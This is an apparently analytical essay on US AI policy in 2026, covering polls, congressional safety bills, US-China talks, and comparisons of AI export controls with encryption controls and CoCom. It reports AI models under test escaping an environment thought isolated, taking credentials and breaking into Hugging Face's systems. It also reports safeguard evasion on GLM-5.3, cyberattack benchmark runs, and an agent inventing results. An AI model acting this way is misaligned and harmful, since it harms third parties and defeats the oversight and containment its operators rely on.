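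China already regulates AI, contrary to the claim that America cannot because China won't. Graylin and Rosenwasser list Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms from 2021, on synthetic media from 2022 and on generative AI from 2023. A company must pass a security assessment and register its model before offering it to the public, and companies had done this for more than 700 models by the end of 2025. Much of this is censorship, and a model that satisfies the censors can still be dangerous in other ways. But Chinese developers closed much of the gap with American ones while subject to compulsory review before release, so such review does not have to stop an industry from advancing quickly.

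### What voters think

Fewer Americans prioritize competing with China on AI than keeping AI under human control or protecting workers. In a poll that AP-NORC published in October 2026, 64 per cent said that AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, and slightly under half said the same of competing with China. The pollster's own summary, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), leads with the same two priorities, human control and protecting workers.

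Respondents to that poll could call everything important, whereas a Politico poll in September asked people whether they would accept a slowdown in AI that might let the United States fall behind. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that respondents were split, even though 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep the lead.

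Comparing the two polls suggests that mentioning competition reduces support for caution, but the questions differed in too many other ways to show it. To measure the effect, a pollster would have to ask two randomly chosen groups the same question about safety rules and mention China to only one of them. The groups would also have to be large, because with 500 people in each, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to six percentage points, as large as many real framing effects.

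Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran a similar experiment in 2018, as part of a survey of 2,000 Americans. They randomly varied what people read about an AI arms race with China, but asked about military spending and cooperation with China, not about safety rules. So we still can't tell from the 2026 polls how much the China argument affects support for regulation. The polls do show that a politician can support safety rules without defying public opinion, especially if the question is about human control or jobs.

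### Three bills after the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. The law firm WilmerHale reported that candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. AI probably decided few races outside some local ones, but it had become an ordinary campaign subject, and the politicians who raised it mostly talked about domestic concerns.

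The three bills that followed had a different emphasis. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, which cut off Fable 5 by private letter in June, and would let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Main sponsors | What sets it apart | Reasons sponsors stressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Trahan; Obernolte sponsored the original | Independent evaluators and no binding federal safety standards | Catastrophic risk, clear rules and American leadership |
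| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | A developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model | Loss of control and the failure to regulate social media |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for what models do to third parties | Models escaping tests and companies policing themselves |

Competition with China influenced the SAFE AI draft least. The draft is unrelated to the encryption bill of the 1990s. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the announcement from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office, does not mention China. Jacobs, a California Democrat, complained that companies write their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments". Maloy, a Utah Republican, wanted outsiders to check the companies' work and wanted Utah to remain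 free to pass its own safeguards.

Schiff, a California Democrat, had given his reasons in September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). He pointed to developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" and said that Congress had already failed on social media by letting companies regulate themselves.

The original FRONTIER Act put more emphasis on competition. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte says the bill would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and keep the country "the global leader in AI". The debate then shifted towards loss of control. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that by August a Virginia Democrat wanted to add rules on containing models, after an incident involving OpenAI and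 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Advocacy groups made a similar case in a September letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). Citing that summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts, they asked for binding federal standards that left states free to go further. The signers included the Center for AI Safety's political arm, the Institute for Family Studies, and Common Sense Media, which works on children's use of technology. This alliance is broader than the one with China hawks, and its members do not need to agree about Taiwan or chips.

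Jacobs and the letter's signatories still mentioned national security, but the threat they described was an American company's model getting out of control. Their language also suited CAISI, the institute that Lutnick had renamed. The SAFE AI draft would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues interpret those powers as enough to let it ban fully automated AI research. CAISI, which survived in 2025 by promising to help innovators, might therefore end up telling them to slow down.

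Anthropic wanted a milder bill and circulated a draft to lawmakers, which leaked. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and thought it might make blocking a dangerous release legally harder than it already was. Anthropic had supported strict limits on what China could buy, so critics could easily contrast that position with the draft.

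None of the three bills is close to becoming law. SAFE AI has one Republican backer and the other two have none. Even if SAFE AI passed, most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The argument about China has lost ground among the people writing the bills, but Trump still supports it. He has already rejected a slowdown because of China, and he could veto any of the bills. Even so, a White House group has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

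### Safety talks with China

The hotline that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 was part of a formal dialogue on AI safety that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng agreed to set up. The White House said the two leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They made no binding agreement at their Washington summit. Trump said he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is" (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026).

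That November, allegations of Chinese spying connected with Nvidia seemed likely to end the talks. MacCarthy (2026) predicted in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* that the talks would continue even as Congress tightened chip controls, and so far he has been right. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days after the remote-access rule came out.

Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he insisted that this had "nothing to do with competition". He also said that American developers had to keep their lead, as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The agreement is hard to check because neither government lets the other inspect its weapons software. BigGo Finance's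 *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a wider understanding but does not specify the guardrails.

The two leaders' public positions in Shenzhen were nearly the reverse of what the race argument predicts. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Xi asked for cooperation to keep AI under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. Xi gave up little by asking, because a country that is behind has good reason to favour rules that would restrain the country ahead, and he did not publicly offer to hold back any Chinese model. American negotiators could find out whether he meant it by proposing a limit on both countries that each could verify. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

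## How AI differs from encryption

The United States dropped its encryption limits mainly because companies feared losing sales, and the fear was credible because any competent foreign firm could write a strong cipher. AI controls will probably fail the same way only if AI resembles encryption in the respects that mattered. These include how easily people can copy the technology, how many countries supply it, how quickly substitutes appear, how much harm it can do and how united the companies that make it are.

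### Copying a program and copying a model

PGP's source code fitted into a book, and the program ran on an ordinary personal computer. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each they fill 2.8 terabytes, so a user would need about 35 of Nvidia's H100 chips just to hold them in memory. A business can rent that many fairly easily, but few individuals own them.

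Using a published model through a hosting company is cheap, though. Britain's AI Security Institute ran simulated cyberattacks with several models, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of one long attempt at about $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Volunteers reproduced PGP in Europe with a book and a scanner. Frontier AI is far more expensive to develop, mainly because of training. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown by a factor of 3.5 each year since 2020. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs roughly 130 to 180 megawatts of power.

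Training methods, however, spread much as ciphers did, through published papers and engineers who change jobs. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 550 in five years, even if chips got no faster. The expense of training therefore delays imitators but does not stop them from eventually matching any particular model.

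### Who has the compute

In 1999, researchers found encryption products from 35 countries, whereas two countries now have most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI chips, estimated in October 2026 that the United States had acquired 72 per cent of the compute added worldwide since 2022, and 78 per cent of that added in the first half of 2026 (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China had about 10 per cent of the compute but 18 per cent of the chips, many of which were weaker models.

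An earlier count by Epoch AI, from May 2025, put the United States' share of the performance of the world's large chip clusters at about three-quarters and China's at 15 per cent. The two estimates measure different things, so they don't show that China's share fell. The October estimate relies mainly on customs records, which show where chips went but not who rents them, so Chinese developers can probably use more than the estimated 10 per cent.

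Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) adds that Nvidia's chips supply over 60 per cent of all AI compute and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. A government can therefore limit AI compute largely through a handful of firms, provided that Taiwan cooperates.

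### Kimi K3 and how fast substitutes appear

Few countries can train a strong model, but anyone with enough chips can run one after its developer publishes the weights. The UK's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested the hacking abilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3. They published their results on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot released the model and shortly before it was due to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* describes two tests.

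ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into an attack in stages, from crashing the software to making it run the attacker's code. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, which the most capable American models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

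The other test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest models finished six and seven times.

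The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one. It had no active defenders, it did not penalise a model for setting off alarms, and its designers had included a way through. The testers also gave each model access to the network at the start. They could run only some of their usual tests on Kimi K3 because of the way Moonshot hosted it. They disabled some safeguards on the American models to measure full ability, so ordinary customers would have got less help from those models than the testers did. With one success in ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

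Moonshot later released the weights under its own licence, as TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms. Around the same time, several groups measured how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with American models of similar ability, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* did much the same for its successor, GLM-5.3. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) looked for the first publicly available closed model with the same score as an open-weight one on a general index.

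| Measurement | Open-weight model | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | About 3 |

Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the gap to the models inside American laboratories is probably larger. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some of the hacking scores come from only a few tests. The trend is unclear. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, which suggests that open models were catching up. But in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) thinks Chinese models could slip to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

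The best encryption ciphers were public, so a Swiss programmer could match the strength of an American product as soon as he had written the code. With AI, defenders have some time to find and repair weaknesses using the best closed models before attackers can run something similar without safeguards.

The foreign substitutes for American AI are also much more popular than foreign encryption was in the 1990s, when officials could reply that hardly anyone used it. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. It also reports that Fireworks, an American company that hosts open models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. That is twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March.

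However, foreign substitutes for American AI models may depend partly on those models. Americans have alleged that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's models, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at cyberattacks. If Chinese developers rely on distillation, they would find it harder to keep up with American models they could not query. Foreign encryption companies did not need this kind of access to American products.

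### Harm to other people

Encryption mostly protects the person using it. It can hide a crime from the police, but it cannot carry out the crime itself. An AI model can help its user attack other people, and it can also cause damage that nobody told it to cause.

There is evidence of misuse, but it is mixed. The Chinese spies who used Anthropic's coding agent in 2025 got into only a few of their targets. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the agent invented some results, so its operators had to check its claims. They also write that campaigns like this one have so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched software.

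More capable models with poor safeguards have appeared since. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open-weight models.

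In July 2026, AI models caused harm through their own actions. OpenAI was testing several models, with reduced safeguards, in what it believed was an isolated environment. The models obtained login credentials, found a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Woodward and Rogoyski object to news reports that the models had "gone rogue". They say the models were doing their assigned task, and that the people responsible had reduced the safeguards and failed to seal the environment.

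Even on that account, no encryption program ever did anything similar. But the incident is a poor argument for export controls, because it happened inside an American company and a licence requirement for foreign customers would not have prevented it.

AI also protects people, so restricting it can do harm, as restrictions did to people who used weak encryption in the 1990s. In July 2025, Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for software flaws, found a critical flaw in the SQLite database program early enough for it to be fixed before attackers could use it. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face used open-weight models to fight off OpenAI's models. The government can still make a stronger case for controlling AI than it could for controlling encryption, because the possible victims include people who never chose to use the technology.

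### A divided industry

Software companies disagreed about tactics in the 1990s, and some promised key recovery to get export licences, but nearly all wanted to sell stronger encryption abroad. AI companies have conflicting interests.

Technology companies split publicly in July 2026, after reports that the US government was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. As Woodward and Rogoyski recount, the Little Tech Association wrote to officials on behalf of 179 founders and companies, asking for continued access to open models. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Palantir and others published a joint statement. They argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure that outsiders cannot inspect. OpenAI and Anthropic were making the opposite case in Washington that week.

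These positions fit the companies' commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Microsoft rents them computers, while OpenAI and Anthropic lose customers to open models. An official who proposes an AI control can therefore often find a large AI company that supports it, which was much harder with encryption. Limits on open weights are the proposal most likely to face a coalition like that of the 1990s, because the companies that oppose them are very rich and can make civil-liberties and security arguments.

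### CoCom

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, is a less familiar precedent that may suit AI chips better. It began in 1949, after the Soviet Union tested a nuclear weapon, and lasted 45 years. The United States and its allies, eventually 17 countries, drew up common lists of strategic goods to keep from the Soviet bloc, especially computers. No treaty bound them, and each government licensed its own exporters. Only the United States also required permission before a foreign buyer resold controlled goods.

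*The Cold War History of Export Controls*, by Galeev and Sastry, concludes that the controls worked "for all intents and purposes". CoCom got the leading industrial countries to restrict the same exports, and the Soviet Union never developed a computer company that could compete abroad. Soviet agents smuggled in many Western machines, but their government used them badly. A truck factory, a weapons plant, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all bid against each other for the same IBM computer.

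That last point also weakens the case that CoCom succeeded. If Soviet planners wasted the computers they had, the country might have fallen behind even without an embargo. CoCom probably weakened an industry that was already weak, but it is hard to say by how much.

CoCom also had serious leaks. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state company, supplied the Soviet Union with restricted computer controls for machine tools, and the ministries that licensed the exports recorded the goods as harmless. Soviet submarines became quieter and harder to find. Galeev and Sastry conclude that controls need a way to track goods after they leave the factory, as supporters of location checks on AI chips want.

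China is harder to constrain with export controls than the Soviet Union was. It sells to the whole world, it can retaliate by withholding rare earth minerals, and it has recruited specialists from ASML and TSMC. The United States set up CoCom before computing became a large industry, but it is trying to assemble a coalition on AI chips when the competition is already under way. Galeev and Sastry therefore expect today's controls to achieve less than their verdict on CoCom might suggest.

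### Chips, closed models and open weights

Woodward and Rogoyski believe the encryption precedent still applies. They attribute the failure of the 1990s controls to academic publication, open-source software and industry pressure, and say that open-weight models "raise the same problem in a new form", because people can copy them at almost no cost. They also see a close parallel between frontier AI and satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, even though many European countries were American allies.

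Leicht thinks that government control of AI could last. He points out that AI depends on large infrastructure and that a government could use the most advanced AI to monitor chips, watch developers who are catching up and widen its own lead. Having a better cipher never gave anyone power over other people's ciphers. He considers open-weight models the hard case because users can train the safeguards out of them, and he expects officials to respond by pressuring the companies that host them.

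The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Leicht's argument is strongest for chips and closed models, while Woodward and Rogoyski compare open weights to encryption.

Each additional chip is expensive to make, unlike a copy of encryption software, and only a few companies supply chips. CoCom is therefore a better guide to chip controls than the encryption fights are. Chip controls become less valuable as China builds more factories and as better training methods reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

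A closed model is even easier to control because the customer never has a copy, but that control worries allies. After the June order against Anthropic's models, France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Europe could afford its own navigation satellites, but Woodward and Rogoyski find no country besides the United States and China on a credible path to independent frontier models. About 70 per cent of national AI projects involve a foreign partner, usually American. An ally that wants a fallback will most likely choose an open-weight model, and the best of those are Chinese.

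Published weights are the part of AI most like encryption, because nobody can recall them. Future models are less like it, because one engineer could write PGP, but somebody has to pay for each new frontier model and then decide to give it away. The companies that give away the most capable models are mostly Chinese. In December, the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's measure, about three months further back than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Beijing could tell the Chinese companies to stop, but Washington has no such power over them. It could forbid American companies to host Chinese models, but that would mainly affect law-abiding users, and attackers could go on running the copies they already have.
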